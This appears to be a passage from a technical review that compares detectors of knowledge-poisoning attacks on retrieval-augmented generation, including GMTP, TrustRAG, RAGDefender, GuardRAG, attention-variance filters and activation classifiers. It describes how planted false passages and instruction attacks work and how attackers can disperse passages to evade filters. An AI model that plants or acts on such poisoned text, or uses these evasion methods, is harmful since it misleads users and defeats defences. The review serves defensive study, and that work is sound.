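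Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, avoid this by testing only the tokens that contribute most to the match. GMTP stands for gradient-based masked token probability, and it works in five steps:

1. For each token in a retrieved passage, the filter computes how strongly a small change in that token's embedding would change the similarity between the passage and the question. This is the size of the gradient: *g* = ‖∇ similarity(question, passage)‖, taken with respect to the token's embedding.
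2. It selects up to ten tokens with the largest gradients, as long as they are above the passage's average.
3. It hides these tokens one at a time. BERT, a model trained to fill gaps in text, estimates how probable the original token was in that position.
4. It averages the five lowest probabilities to get the passage's P-score.
5. It removes the passage if the P-score is below a threshold.

In one planted text from the tests, a meaningless string containing "sweaters" and "cheerleading" comes before a readable claim about school uniforms. These words help the text match a question about uniforms in private schools, but BERT would be unlikely to predict them from the surrounding words.

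The threshold comes mostly from honest data. Kim and colleagues take 1,000 training questions, average the P-scores of passages known to be relevant to them, and multiply by 0.1. For Natural Questions with the DPR retriever, the average was 0.225, so the threshold was 0.0225. In the tests, relevant honest passages had an average P-score of 0.29 and planted ones 0.0002. This gap is so wide that the exact threshold hardly affects detection, and the filter still removed at least 98% of planted passages when the researchers used random honest passages to set it. However, they used attack results to choose the multiplier, recommending at least 0.1 because the filter then removed over 90% of planted passages in every test.

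The main tests used 200 questions per benchmark, with ten retrieved passages per question and Llama 2 to answer them. For the PoisonedRAG attack, the researchers planted five passages per question, each with a false answer and 30 tokens tuned to the retriever. With DPR as the retriever, GMTP removed at least 99.9% of the planted passages that reached the retrieved set. Attack success fell from 80.0% to 3.5% on Natural Questions, from 89.5% to 7.5% on HotpotQA and from 72.5% to 4.5% on MS-MARCO.

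But an ordinary perplexity filter also removed at least 99.6% of these passages. This seems to contradict Zou and colleagues, who found that tuning a passage to the retriever made it only slightly easier to detect by perplexity. The results probably differ because Zou and colleagues started the tuning from the user's question, while Kim and colleagues started from 30 blank tokens and ended up with gibberish.

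GMTP did clearly better than perplexity against AdvDecoding, an attack that also tries to keep its added words natural. With DPR, perplexity caught 21% to 62% of those passages, depending on the benchmark, and GMTP caught all of them. However, the AdvDecoding passages in this test contained an instruction to refuse any question that mentioned an iPhone instead of a false answer, and only 70 to 133 of them were retrieved for each benchmark's 200 questions. In the main tests, GMTP had no real advantage over perplexity in detecting passages that carry a whole false answer.

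Unlike Edemacu and colleagues, Kim and colleagues report a false-positive rate. GMTP removed about 4–5% of honest passages from sets without an attack, or roughly one passage for every two questions when the system retrieves ten. The removed passages seem to include some of the most useful ones. On MS-MARCO with DPR, a standard score for how highly the system ranks relevant passages fell by 23%, from 0.171 to 0.132, far more than removing 5% of passages at random should cause. With another retriever, Contriever, the share of MS-MARCO questions answered correctly without an attack fell from 71.0% to 59.5%. The effect varied, and in one test on Natural Questions with DPR the ranking score rose.

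Rare words are a likely cause, since Kim and colleagues note that relevant passages can contain a few important words to which BERT assigns a low probability. For example, the name of an obscure composer may be the answer the user wants but nearly impossible to guess when masked.

GMTP is suited to detecting attacks that add unnatural words to get a passage retrieved, and it catches a smaller share of passages as attackers add fewer of these words. On Natural Questions, it removed 96% of the retrieved planted passages when each PoisonedRAG passage had five tuned tokens, but 50% when each had one. The number of planted passages retrieved also fell with less tuning, from 773 of 1,000 with 30 tokens to 282 with one.

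The usual PoisonedRAG passage needs no tuned tokens, because it copies the question or discusses the same subject. Kim and colleagues did not test GMTP on naturally written false text and say that it may struggle there. If "towers" occurs in both the copied question and the false statement, BERT can use one occurrence to guess the other, so the repetition that raises a passage's Freq-Density could make GMTP less likely to flag it.

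## Measurements of position in embedding space: lone outliers and tight clusters

A fluent false passage can pass every test of its wording and still lie in an unusual place relative to the other passages. The embeddings that match passages to a question also allow a detector to compare the passages with each other. Detectors usually compute the cosine similarity of two embeddings, or scale both to length 1 and take the straight-line distance between them. For vectors of length 1, either number gives the other:

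distance² = 2 − 2 × cosine similarity

Two embeddings that point the same way have a distance of 0, and two at right angles have a distance of about 1.41. A cosine of 0.98, which indicates a near-copy, corresponds to a distance of 0.2.

A detector can look for a passage that lies far from the other retrieved passages in embedding space, in the hope that text written for an attack differs from genuine text. It can also look for a group of passages packed too closely together, because an attacker who plants several passages for one question repeats the same claim in them. On the same retrieved set, the first method deletes the most isolated passage and the second deletes the least isolated ones.

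### A passage far from the rest

Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, looked for outliers mainly in medical collections. Their attacker copies a user's question and appends other text, such as false treatment advice or someone's private data. A distance adjusted to the spread of the data separated these documents from clean ones, but the length of the embeddings and the ordinary distance between them did not.

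The adjustment matters because embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the embeddings of honest passages typically vary by 0.2 in one direction and by 0.01 in another. Ordinary distance treats a shift of 0.1 the same in both directions, even though it is only half the usual variation in the first and ten times the usual variation in the second.

Xian and colleagues also explain why such a document is still retrieved easily. If the appended text has an embedding roughly at right angles to the question's, adding it moves the document's embedding sideways:

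embedding(question + text) ≈ embedding(question) + *v*, with *v* perpendicular to embedding(question)

The dot product with the question then stays about the same as if the document contained only the question. Honest medical passages are often nearly perpendicular to the questions that retrieve them. Because the poisoned document stays near the question, it also tends to be nearly perpendicular to the honest passages, and the adjusted distance can detect this.

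The paper reports near-perfect detection, including for PoisonedRAG passages. This is encouraging for cases with only one planted passage, since the method doesn't need a second one for comparison. But the explanation relies on poisoned passages copying the question and honest passages matching it poorly. A false sentence in the style of an encyclopaedia need not contain the question, and on a well-covered subject the honest passages may also lie close to the question, so the explanation gives no reason to expect that such a sentence will stand out.

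### Several passages that make the same claim

Most recent filters of this kind look for clusters. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) divides the retrieved passages into two groups with K-means, which assigns each passage to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats. It treats a very tight group as suspicious, but before deleting the group it checks how much wording the members share, using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common. This check protects honest passages grouped with a single planted one. In a second stage, a language model compares the remaining passages with what it learned in training and sets aside those that conflict.

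*SeCon-RAG* (2025) also uses K-means, but deletes each document that is too similar to the centre of its cluster. Read literally, this rule also deletes any document that forms a cluster by itself, because its similarity to its own centre is 1.

Clustering can remove legitimate passages. With BGE, one of three encoders that Zhou and colleagues tested, TrustRAG's first stage removed 12% of the legitimate passages from unattacked sets on Natural Questions, 19% on HotpotQA and 33% on MS MARCO. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* also reports that TrustRAG flags many legitimate texts on all three benchmarks.

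### How RAGDefender estimates the number of planted passages

RAGDefender, which Kim, Lee and Koo (2025) describe in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, first estimates how many passages are false and then chooses which ones to delete. It needs no additional calls to a language model. For questions that one passage can answer, it works as follows:

1. It starts with each passage in a group of its own and merges similar groups until two remain.
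2. It finds the five most important words in the retrieved set with TF-IDF, a standard measure that gives more weight to words that are frequent in a passage but rare across the set. It then counts the passages that contain at least three of them.
3. If more than half of the passages do, it takes the size of the larger group as its estimate, *N*. Otherwise it takes the size of the smaller group.
4. It selects the *N*(*N* − 1)/2 most similar pairs of passages, or one pair if the formula gives zero. Each passage's score is the sum of its squared similarities in those pairs.
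5. It deletes the *N* passages with the highest scores.

Answers in HotpotQA draw on several articles, so the honest passages are more varied and steps 1 to 3 work less well. For this dataset, RAGDefender instead counts the passages whose mean and median similarity to the others are both higher than the mean and median for the whole set.

Kim, Lee and Koo give a small example with the question "What is the capital of France?" Four planted passages name Marseille, Strasbourg, Toulouse and Nice, and one honest passage describes Paris as the heart of France. The clustering separates the four from the one. Four of the five passages contain at least two of the three important words, "capital", "France" and "city", so RAGDefender estimates that four are planted. Four passages form six pairs, and the six most similar pairs all come from the planted group, so RAGDefender deletes those four passages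 and keeps the one about Paris.

RAGDefender would make the same decision if the honest and planted labels were reversed. Suppose four honest passages stated that Paris is the capital and one planted passage described Marseille as the heart of France. If the distances and word counts were the same, RAGDefender would delete the four honest passages. It treats agreement as a sign of planting, which works only if honest passages seldom agree.

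The tests largely guaranteed this, because only the planted passages repeated an answer. On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, each question came with one honest passage that contained the answer and four that were only loosely related. The researchers then added 5, 10, 20 or 30 planted passages.

### RAGDefender's results

With 20 planted passages per question on Natural Questions, RAGDefender detected 94% of them and estimated their number at 21.4 on average. If it deleted as many passages as it estimated, it removed about 18.8 planted passages and 2.6 of the five clean ones. This seems inconsistent with the paper's claim, in a discussion of missed attacks, that there were no false positives. The paper also gives the size of the retrieved set as five, which can't be right for a set containing 20 planted passages.

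With those 20 passages, GPT-4o still answered with 73% to 75% accuracy, and attack success was 3% for all three attacks tested. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's average success across six language models fell from 10% with five planted passages to 5% with 30, as more planted text made the cluster easier to find. On MS MARCO, it rose from 7% to 12%.

RAGDefender's performance also depended on the surrounding system. In BlendedRAG, which combines search by meaning with search by exact words, RAGDefender reduced attack success on MS MARCO only from 87% to 78%, with 30 planted passages and a small Llama model. Kim, Lee and Koo add that performance can be inconsistent when the system retrieves more than ten passages. They give no figures for this and argue that three to five passages is usually best, but many poisoning experiments retrieve ten.

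### GuardRAG and the threshold for a cluster

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) retrieves ten passages instead of the basic system's five, to give the filter more honest text for comparison. If two passages have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, it keeps only the higher-ranked one. It then clusters the remaining passages.

It sets the clustering threshold separately for each question by finding each passage's distance to its nearest neighbour, sorting these distances and taking the midpoint of the largest gap. In one test question, the right answer is that an international football statistics body voted Kasper Schmeichel's father the world's best goalkeeper in 1992, but five planted passages give the answer as the world's best defender. The planted passages have nearest-neighbour distances between 0.32 and 0.36, and the other five have distances between 0.61 and 0.95. This puts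 the threshold at about 0.49, so only the planted passages merge.

GuardRAG then considers clusters with at least three members and deletes the one with the highest score:

suspicion = similarity of the cluster's centre to the question × log(cluster size + 1) ÷ average distance from the centre

GuardRAG sets no minimum score for deletion, so whenever at least one cluster of three exists, it deletes a cluster, even if nobody has attacked the system. The main protection for clean sets is a cap of 0.702 on the threshold, above which GuardRAG does no merging. Jiao and colleagues set the cap at 0.8 times the average distance between honest passages in a calibration sample, which was 0.877. But elsewhere they report average distances between honest passages of only 0.65 to 0.68. If those lower values are typical, the cap still allows GuardRAG to merge a lot of honest text.

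There is strong evidence that planted passages cluster together. Jiao and colleagues analysed 900 cases: three attacks on 100 questions from each of three benchmarks. In 896 cases, the planted passages were on average closer to one another than to honest passages, and in 862 they all fell into a single cluster. The GuardRAG defence reduced the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 77% to 6% on HotpotQA, with five planted passages per question and Llama 2 as the answering model.

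A separate test with three planted passages compared the effects of filtering and wider retrieval. Without filtering, retrieving ten passages instead of five reduced attack success only from 76% to 74%. Filtering five passages reduced it to 8%, with 60% accuracy, and filtering ten reduced it to 3%, with 86% accuracy. Most of the protection therefore came from deleting the cluster, while wider retrieval left the model with more unpoisoned passages after filtering.

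GuardRAG can delete honest passages when they agree with each other. For a question asking which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in, it put five planted passages and four honest ones into the same cluster and deleted all nine. The only remaining passage was an advertisement for apartments. The model still gave the right county, presumably from memory. In another test, Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to sets with no planted passages. GuardRAG deleted 36% of the honest passages, and accuracy fell from 90% on the original sets to 72%.

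This conflicts with the formal argument for detection, in which a planted passage is easier to recognise when several honest passages support the right answer. A cluster filter is more likely to delete those honest passages than any others.

The filters also depend on attackers keeping their passages close together. When attackers wrote planted passages to be less similar to each other, 15% of attacks on MS MARCO still succeeded against RAGDefender. An attacker who used GuardRAG's feedback to choose five dispersed passages succeeded on 23% of HotpotQA questions.

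### When the attacker plants only one passage

A single planted passage can't form a cluster with other planted passages. The finding in 896 of 900 cases can't apply here because it compares planted passages with each other. A detector can only measure the planted passage's distance from the honest ones, which may be ordinary.

The following invented distances, for the question about the towers of the Sagrada Família, show the difference. Each number is the distance from a passage to its nearest neighbour:

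| Passage | One planted | Three planted |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: news report that five towers are complete | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Honest: encyclopaedia article on the church | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Honest: biography of its architect | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Honest: visitor's guide to Barcelona | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Planted: three towers are complete | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Planted: second version of that claim | – | 0.34 |
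| Planted: third version of that claim | – | 0.37 |

With three planted passages, the largest gap is between 0.37 and 0.55, so GuardRAG sets its threshold at 0.46 and deletes the cluster formed by the three false passages. With one planted passage, the largest gap is between 0.55 and 0.62, so the threshold is 0.585. The planted passage merges with its nearest neighbour, the news report, but a group of two is too small to delete, so GuardRAG keeps every passage. A detector that deletes the most isolated passage would remove the visitor's guide in both cases.

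RAGDefender could perform worse. If it correctly estimates that one passage is planted, it examines only the most similar pair, here the false claim and the news report. Both get the same score, and the published formula has no rule for breaking the tie, so RAGDefender may delete the news report, the only passage with the right answer. If the most similar pair were two honest passages, it would delete one of them and keep the planted passage.

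Measured distances suggest that a planted passage can indeed sit among honest ones. These are Jiao and colleagues' averages for PoisonedRAG:

| Benchmark | Between planted passages | Between honest passages | Between planted and honest passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| MS MARCO | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, a planted passage is on average slightly farther from honest passages than they are from each other. On MS MARCO it is closer to them than they are to each other, so a search for outliers would tend to pick an honest passage instead. Individual questions can differ from these averages, but a gap of 0.04 on Natural Questions is too small to help an outlier detector much.

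One of RAGDefender's failures shows how this can happen. The question is which county Berne, New York, is in. The genuine passage is a property advertisement that mentions Albany County. The planted passage describes Berne as a popular town and says it is in Saratoga County, not Albany County. Both passages are about the same small town and name Albany County, so their embeddings are likely to be similar even though the passages contradict each other.

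Zhou and colleagues give the most detailed results for one planted passage. They tested PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions with five retrieved passages and an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model:

| Planted passages | Attack success, no defence | Clustering only | Both TrustRAG stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

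A second planted passage made the attack much less successful against the clustering stage. With BGE, TrustRAG's F1 score, which combines the share of planted passages it deleted with the share of its deletions that were correct, was 89.5% for two planted passages and 3.0% for one, so it hardly ever identified a single planted passage. Something else must explain most of the drop from 73% to 50%, but Zhou and colleagues don't discuss the cause. With GPT-4o as the answering model, clustering reduced the success of a single planted passage only from 39% to 35%.

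The score is low partly by design, because the ROUGE-L check prevents TrustRAG from filtering mixed groups. Without that check, the F1 score for one planted passage rose to between 27.5% and 35.8%, depending on the encoder, but the filter deleted almost half of the clean passages. Randomly deleting each of five passages with 50% probability would give an F1 score of about 29%.

Kim, Lee and Koo report one test of the RAGDefender filter against a single planted passage, on HotpotQA with the small model Vicuna-7B. The attack succeeded on 20% of the questions, the same rate as with equal numbers of planted and honest passages. They present this as evidence that the filter works when very few passages are planted, but they don't give the success rate without the filter for that test, so we can't tell how much the filter helped.

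Jiao and colleagues report results for three and five planted passages but not for one. They acknowledge that the pattern may be too weak when few planted passages are retrieved. Because of its minimum cluster size, GuardRAG can delete one or two planted passages only if it also deletes honest text.

TrustRAG's much better final result, in which one planted passage succeeds 9% of the time, comes from its second stage. That stage uses the passages' claims and what the model learned in training, and ignores the position of the embeddings. It therefore depends on how much the model has learned. On HotpotQA, the same Llama model answered only 38% of the questions correctly without retrieval, compared with 70% on Natural Questions, and a single planted passage still succeeded 18% of the time.

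## Measurements inside the model: attention and activations

A single planted passage can be fluent, share no more words with the question than a genuine passage does, and have an embedding that falls among those of genuine passages. But if it changes the answer, the model must have used it, and a defender who can read the model's internal values can look for signs of that use. Much of the research on these signs examines attention.

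### Why the words of an answer draw attention

A language model writes one token at a time. For each new token, many small components called attention heads compare the current position with every earlier token. Each head converts its comparisons into weights:

weight on token *j* = exp(match with *j*) / sum of exp(match) over all earlier tokens

The weights add up to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it. The head then uses them to mix information from the earlier tokens:

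output of the head = sum over all tokens of (weight on the token × the token's information vector)

A model that answers from retrieved passages mostly reuses words from them, so it tends to give more attention to the places where those words occur. Choudhary and colleagues draw on earlier work on speeding up language models, which found that a few "heavy hitter" tokens receive most of the attention. They found that in successful attacks these tokens were concentrated in the planted passage and were typically words from the target answer. In the Sagrada Família example, tokens such as "3", "of" and "6" in the planted passage received more attention than many entire honest passages.

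Across all successful attacks, the top token in a planted passage had 2.6 to 6 times the attention weight of the top token in an honest one, depending on the model and dataset. The ratio was lowest for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, where the honest passages also contained tokens with high attention weights.

A true answer should draw attention for the same reason, so if only one honest passage gives it, that passage may receive as much attention as a planted one.

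### The normalised passage attention score

Choudhary and colleagues reduce the attention weights to one number per passage:

1. The model answers from the whole retrieved set, and the filter records the weight from each answer token to each token in the prompt.
2. The filter averages these weights over all layers and heads. The result, *A*[*i*, *j*], is the average weight from answer token *i* to prompt token *j*.
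3. In each passage, it finds the α tokens with the most attention and adds up their weights over all answer tokens.
4. It divides each passage's sum by the total for the retrieved set and multiplies by 100.

In symbols:

score(passage) = Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *A*[*i*, *j*], where *j* runs over the passage's top α tokens

normalised score = 100 × score(passage) / sum of the scores of all *k* passages

The normalised score is a percentage, and with ten passages it always averages 10%. Choudhary and colleagues tested α = 5, α = 10 and α = ∞, which counts every token. A small α prevents a long passage from scoring high just because many tokens each receive a little attention. Ideally, α would equal the number of heavily weighted tokens in the planted passage, but that number depends on the length of the target answer, which the defender doesn't know.

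### How the Attention-Variance Filter decides

When all the passages in a clean set are relevant, the scores are roughly equal, apart from a slight advantage for passages near the end of the prompt. A planted passage that takes a large share makes the scores more uneven. The Attention-Variance Filter measures this unevenness by the variance of the scores:

1. It scores the passages once and reorders them by score, to reduce the effect of position.
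2. It runs the model on the reordered set and calculates the variance of the new scores.
3. If the variance is 26.2 or less, it keeps the remaining passages.
4. Otherwise, it drops the passage with the highest score and returns to step 2. It stops once it has removed as many passages as the defender assumes the attacker controls.

Choudhary and colleagues set the threshold at the mean plus one standard deviation of the variance for unattacked RealtimeQA sets, calculated with Llama 2 and α = ∞. They used the resulting threshold, 26.2, for every model, dataset and value of α.

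Suppose that one of ten passages has a score of 28% and the other nine have 8% each. The mean is 10%, so:

variance = [(28 − 10)² + 9 × (8 − 10)²] / 10 = (324 + 36) / 10 = 36

This is above 26.2, so the filter drops the passage with 28%. If the highest score is *s* and the other nine are equal, the variance is (*s* − 10)²/9, so the filter drops a passage only if *s* is above about 25.4%. A planted passage could therefore receive a quarter of the attention, three times as much as each honest passage, and remain in the set. If the honest scores are uneven, they add to the variance, and the filter drops the top passage at a lower *s*.

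The filter can miss planted passages when several of them share the attention. If four planted passages each get 16% of the attention and six honest ones each get 6%, the variance is only 24.

In the main tests, the attacker planted one passage and the filter could remove at most one. That cap matched the attack and limited the damage to clean sets, but a real operator would have to guess how many passages had been planted. The filter also adds computation to each question. Reading the attention weights takes little, but the published procedure has to run the model once to sort the passages, again to score them, and a third time if it drops one.

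### Results with one planted passage in ten

Choudhary and colleagues used 100 questions from each dataset and five models: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral-7B, a small DeepSeek-R1 model and GPT-4o. The main tests covered Natural Questions and two versions of RealtimeQA, one with short answers and one with multiple-choice answers. They took the honest passages from Google Search and put the planted passage in a random position. The two main attacks were PoisonedRAG and an instruction attack, in which the planted passage consists of an instruction to give the target answer.

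In the distinguishability game, the attention-based defender picked the set with the higher variance as the corrupted one. Counting only successful attacks, it was right 78% of the time on average, but results ranged from 41% to 99% across combinations of model, dataset, attack and α. The lowest result, for Llama 3.1 and PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions with α = 5, is below the 50% expected from guessing. PoisonedRAG succeeded on only 6% to 11% of the Natural Questions in these tests, so each detection rate for that attack and dataset is based on roughly six to eleven questions per run, with five runs.

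The filter's effect on PoisonedRAG, averaged over the five models, was as follows:

| Dataset | Attack success: no filter | α = 5 | α = ∞ | Robust accuracy: no filter | α = 5 | α = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 22.3% | 11.0% | 8.0% | 44.6% | 49.9% | 52.1% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 22.7% | 10.5% | 7.8% | 46.1% | 54.1% | 57.1% |
| Natural Questions | 7.7% | 6.0% | 3.7% | 51.0% | 52.5% | 53.3% |

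These averages use a fixed α. The averages in the paper seem to take the best α for each model and attack, which an operator couldn't choose without knowing the results. On multiple-choice RealtimeQA, for example, the paper's average robust accuracy over both attacks is 55.7%.

The filter was more useful against the instruction attack, which succeeded more often. With α = ∞, it reduced that attack's average success from 35% to under 8%. For Mistral-7B and Llama 2, the researchers also checked which passage the filter removed. It was the planted one in 86% of successful attacks, but in only 47% for Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions with PoisonedRAG and α = 5.

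CorruptRAG, the attack that presents the correct answer as outdated, was harder to stop in some tests. With Llama 2 on short-answer RealtimeQA, it succeeded on 63% of questions without the filter, 39% with α = ∞ and 15% with α = 5. Although α = ∞ did best against PoisonedRAG, the smaller α worked much better here, so an operator can't choose α from the PoisonedRAG results alone.

Choudhary and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 4–6% on clean sets. The largest loss in the Google Search tests was 8.4 percentage points, for GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions. With passages from Wikipedia, the loss depended heavily on α. Mistral-7B's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 59% to 43% with α = 5 but didn't fall with α = ∞. One possible reason is that the researchers had set the threshold for scores that count every token (α = ∞), and scores based on five tokens (α = 5) may vary more.

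The filter also deletes clean passages more often on some datasets than on others. With α = ∞, it removed a passage from about 10% of clean sets for multiple-choice RealtimeQA, 25% for the short-answer version and 36% for Natural Questions. Raising the threshold from 26.2 to 40 reduced the Natural Questions figure only to about 25%. In many clean sets, then, attention is as uneven as it is under attack, probably because one passage answers the question much better than the rest.

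A defence by Xiang and colleagues answers from each passage separately and keeps the keywords that recur. On average, 4.0% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 5.8% against the attention filter. But its robust accuracy was lower in 17 of 30 comparisons, because it also discarded useful text. When Choudhary and colleagues applied the attention filter first and then this defence, average attack success fell to 1.2%.

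### How much of the signal comes from passage length

The PoisonedRAG tests may be flawed because the planted passages were longer than the honest ones. Choudhary and colleagues put each planted text in twice, as in the tower example. They measured an average length of 369 to 391 characters for the planted passages and about 192 for the honest ones.

Length alone could produce part of the effect when α = ∞. If the model spread its attention evenly over all the text, a 390-character passage alongside nine 192-character passages would score about 18%, instead of 10%. The variance would be about 7.8, which is too low to trigger the filter but could help a defender who only has to choose the set with the higher variance.

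The instruction attack provides a useful comparison, because its passages were about as long as honest ones or shorter. These are the average identification rates over three datasets and the four models whose attention the researchers could read:

| Attack | Length of planted passage | α = 5 | α = 10 | α = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 369–391 characters | 67% | 70% | 82% |
| Instruction attack | 150–197 characters | 86% | 86% | 81% |

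Counting every token improved identification of the long PoisonedRAG passages by 15 percentage points and made identification of the shorter instruction passages slightly worse. A length effect would produce this pattern. The clearest case is the instruction attack on Natural Questions with Mistral-7B, where the planted passages were shorter than the honest ones and identification fell from 79% with α = 5 to 48% with α = ∞.

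Length doesn't explain the whole signal, though. With α = 5, the defender still identified 67% of the PoisonedRAG sets, and the filter reduced average attack success from 17.6% to 9.2%. With α = ∞, attack success fell to 6.5%. These comparisons suggest that length bias explains some of the filter's effectiveness, although the paper concludes from its length measurements that it does not.

Even α = 5 doesn't remove the effect of repetition. If a planted passage contains "3" twice, an answer token has two chances to be among the passage's top five. But the second copy might only divide the attention that a single "3" would have received. A test with unrepeated passages of normal length would settle this, but the paper doesn't make that comparison for PoisonedRAG.

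### D-SCAN and the entropy of attention

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, a paper from August 2026, correct for length differently. They add up all the attention a passage receives and divide by its number of tokens. They then turn these densities into shares that add up to 1 and calculate the entropy, which measures how evenly the shares are spread:

document attention entropy = −Σ (share × log of share)

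If five passages get equal shares of the attention, the entropy is log 5 = 1.61. It falls to 1.43 if two planted passages get 35% each and the other three get 10% each, and to 0 if one passage gets all the attention.

Their detector, D-SCAN, combines this entropy with other measures of how attention is distributed over passages and tokens. It uses a linear classifier, which multiplies each measure by a learned weight and adds up the results. Unlike the Attention-Variance Filter, D-SCAN must be trained on examples of attacks.

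The tests used 2Wiki, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, three benchmarks whose questions require facts from several documents. Each retrieved set had five passages, and Ren and colleagues made an attacked version by replacing two of them with texts written in the style of PoisonedRAG. D-SCAN's AUC, the chance that it scores a random attacked set above a random clean one, was 0.93 on 2Wiki, 0.83 on HotpotQA and 0.91 on MuSiQue.

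These results used ten generated answers per question. With one answer, as in normal use, the AUC was between 0.80 and 0.88. For comparison, the researchers asked general language models whether a set was poisoned. Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.79 to 0.85, and two larger Qwen models did worse.

Removing the measures for whole documents lowered D-SCAN's AUC by 0.068 on average, and removing the token measures lowered it by 0.066. On HotpotQA, the token measures mattered more. Ren and colleagues nevertheless regard attention across documents as the dominant signal, because D-SCAN became less accurate without the document measures.

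The choice of benchmarks may also have made detection easier. A clean set for these questions often spreads the necessary facts over several passages, while a planted passage gives the whole answer at once. A model should process the two kinds of set differently even if the complete answer is true. Separating the effect of falsehood from that of completeness would require clean sets in which one or two honest passages give the whole correct answer, and the researchers report no such test.

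Dividing attention by length may introduce another bias. In tests like these, Wikipedia passages usually have about 100 words, while PoisonedRAG prompts its writing model for about 30. If a short and a long passage receive the same total attention, the short one has the higher density. Ren and colleagues don't give the passage lengths, so it is hard to say how much this affected the results. Two of the five passages were planted, so the results also don't show how well D-SCAN would detect one planted passage in ten.

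### Attacked answers can be more confident

Another signal that could be measured is the model's uncertainty. Ren and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 was more certain of its answers under attack, although a planted passage that contradicts honest ones might be expected to make it less certain. On training questions from 2Wiki, the average probability the model gave to each token of its answer was higher under attack and varied less. When they generated ten answers to the same question, the attacked answers also resembled each other more.

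This probably happens because a planted passage states an answer plainly, whereas clean passages may require the model to combine facts or may not contain the answer. A detector that flags uncertain answers would therefore tend to flag those based on clean passages. Flagging confident answers instead wouldn't help much either, since a clear and true passage should also make a model confident.

### Detectors that learn from activations

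Besides computing attention weights, a model represents each token at every layer as a long list of numbers, called activations. These can contain much more information than a passage's share of attention, but a defender has to train a classifier to interpret them.

Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, record the activations of the last prompt token at every layer, just before the model begins its answer. They train a neural network to place activations from the same class close together and those from different classes far apart. To judge a new answer, the detector finds the most similar of 100 labelled examples and copies its label. It flags the whole answer but does not identify the planted passage.

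On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, RevPRAG detected 97.0% to 99.4% of poisoned answers, depending on the model. On Natural Questions, it wrongly flagged 0.6% to 1.9% of correct ones. These are the best detection figures for any method based on a model's internals, but the task was unusually easy. The attacker planted five texts per question and the system retrieved five passages, so planted text could fill the whole set. The two classes were also very clear-cut, because Tan and colleagues left out clean sets that led to wrong answers and attacks that failed to produce the target answer. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise five similar texts that all support one answer, so the results are little evidence of how it would respond to one false passage among accurate ones.

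When Ren and colleagues tested RevPRAG with two planted passages out of five, its AUC was only 0.71 to 0.75. The two studies share only one benchmark, HotpotQA, and the later one included failed attacks, so the number of planted passages may not be the only reason for the difference.

Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues (2026), in *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals*, use activations from the reranker instead of the answering model. The reranker is a cross-encoder, which processes the question and a passage together and scores the passage's relevance. Their defence, CEG-RAG, detects whether the retrieved set contains planted text, identifies suspicious passages and replaces them before the model answers. On Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, it detected more than 85% of poisoned sets with very few false positives and reduced attack success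 by an average of 89%.

An operator can run such a reranker even if the answering model is closed. But the reranker's activations come from judging relevance, before any answer exists, so they can't show which passage the answering model relied on. CEG-RAG's success therefore supports the idea that planted text in these tests differs from genuine text, but not the argument that a passage's influence on the answer reveals that it was planted.

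### Does high attention show that a passage caused the answer?

Choudhary and colleagues describe attention only as "a lightweight, empirically motivated proxy". One reason for caution is that an attention head multiplies each token's weight by its information vector, so a token with a high weight and a small vector adds little. Later layers can also amplify or cancel what a head contributes. The researchers add that an attacker who optimises against the filter can partly suppress the attention signal and still get the target answer.

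Ren and colleagues go further and conclude that attacks succeed by hijacking the model's attention. But in their own results, D-SCAN still detected attacks well when the model did not give the target answer, so attention can concentrate on planted text without the attack succeeding. Detection was better for successful attacks, which suggests that attention and influence are related but not the same.

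Deleting a passage gives more direct evidence of its effect on the answer than its attention score does. When the Attention-Variance Filter drops the highest-scoring passage and the target answer disappears, the deletion shows that the passage mattered. The filter's results therefore suggest that high attention often identifies a decisive passage, but they don't show that the attention itself transmitted the influence.

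#### Measuring the effect of small changes

A gradient measures how much a small change in a token would change the model's output, which is closer to a causal question. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, use gradients in a detector called TRACE:

influence of a token = ‖∇ log P("Yes, the answer is:")‖, taken with respect to the token's embedding

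TRACE finds the five most influential tokens in each retrieved passage, joins neighbouring ones into phrases and looks for phrases that recur in several passages. It then repeats the calculation with each recurring phrase as the predicted text, and flags the set of passages if influential words again recur across them. When the first step required recurrence in four passages and the second in three, TRACE detected 88% of attacks and flagged 13% of clean sets, averaged over three models and three benchmarks.

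The tokens with the most influence, as measured by gradients, were often not the answer. TRACE normally ignores punctuation, and when Chen and colleagues included it, the share of clean sets flagged rose from 13% to 73%. On HotpotQA, with a more sensitive setting, TRACE detected over 90% of attacks, but the words it identified matched the target answer in only about 70% to 82% of cases.

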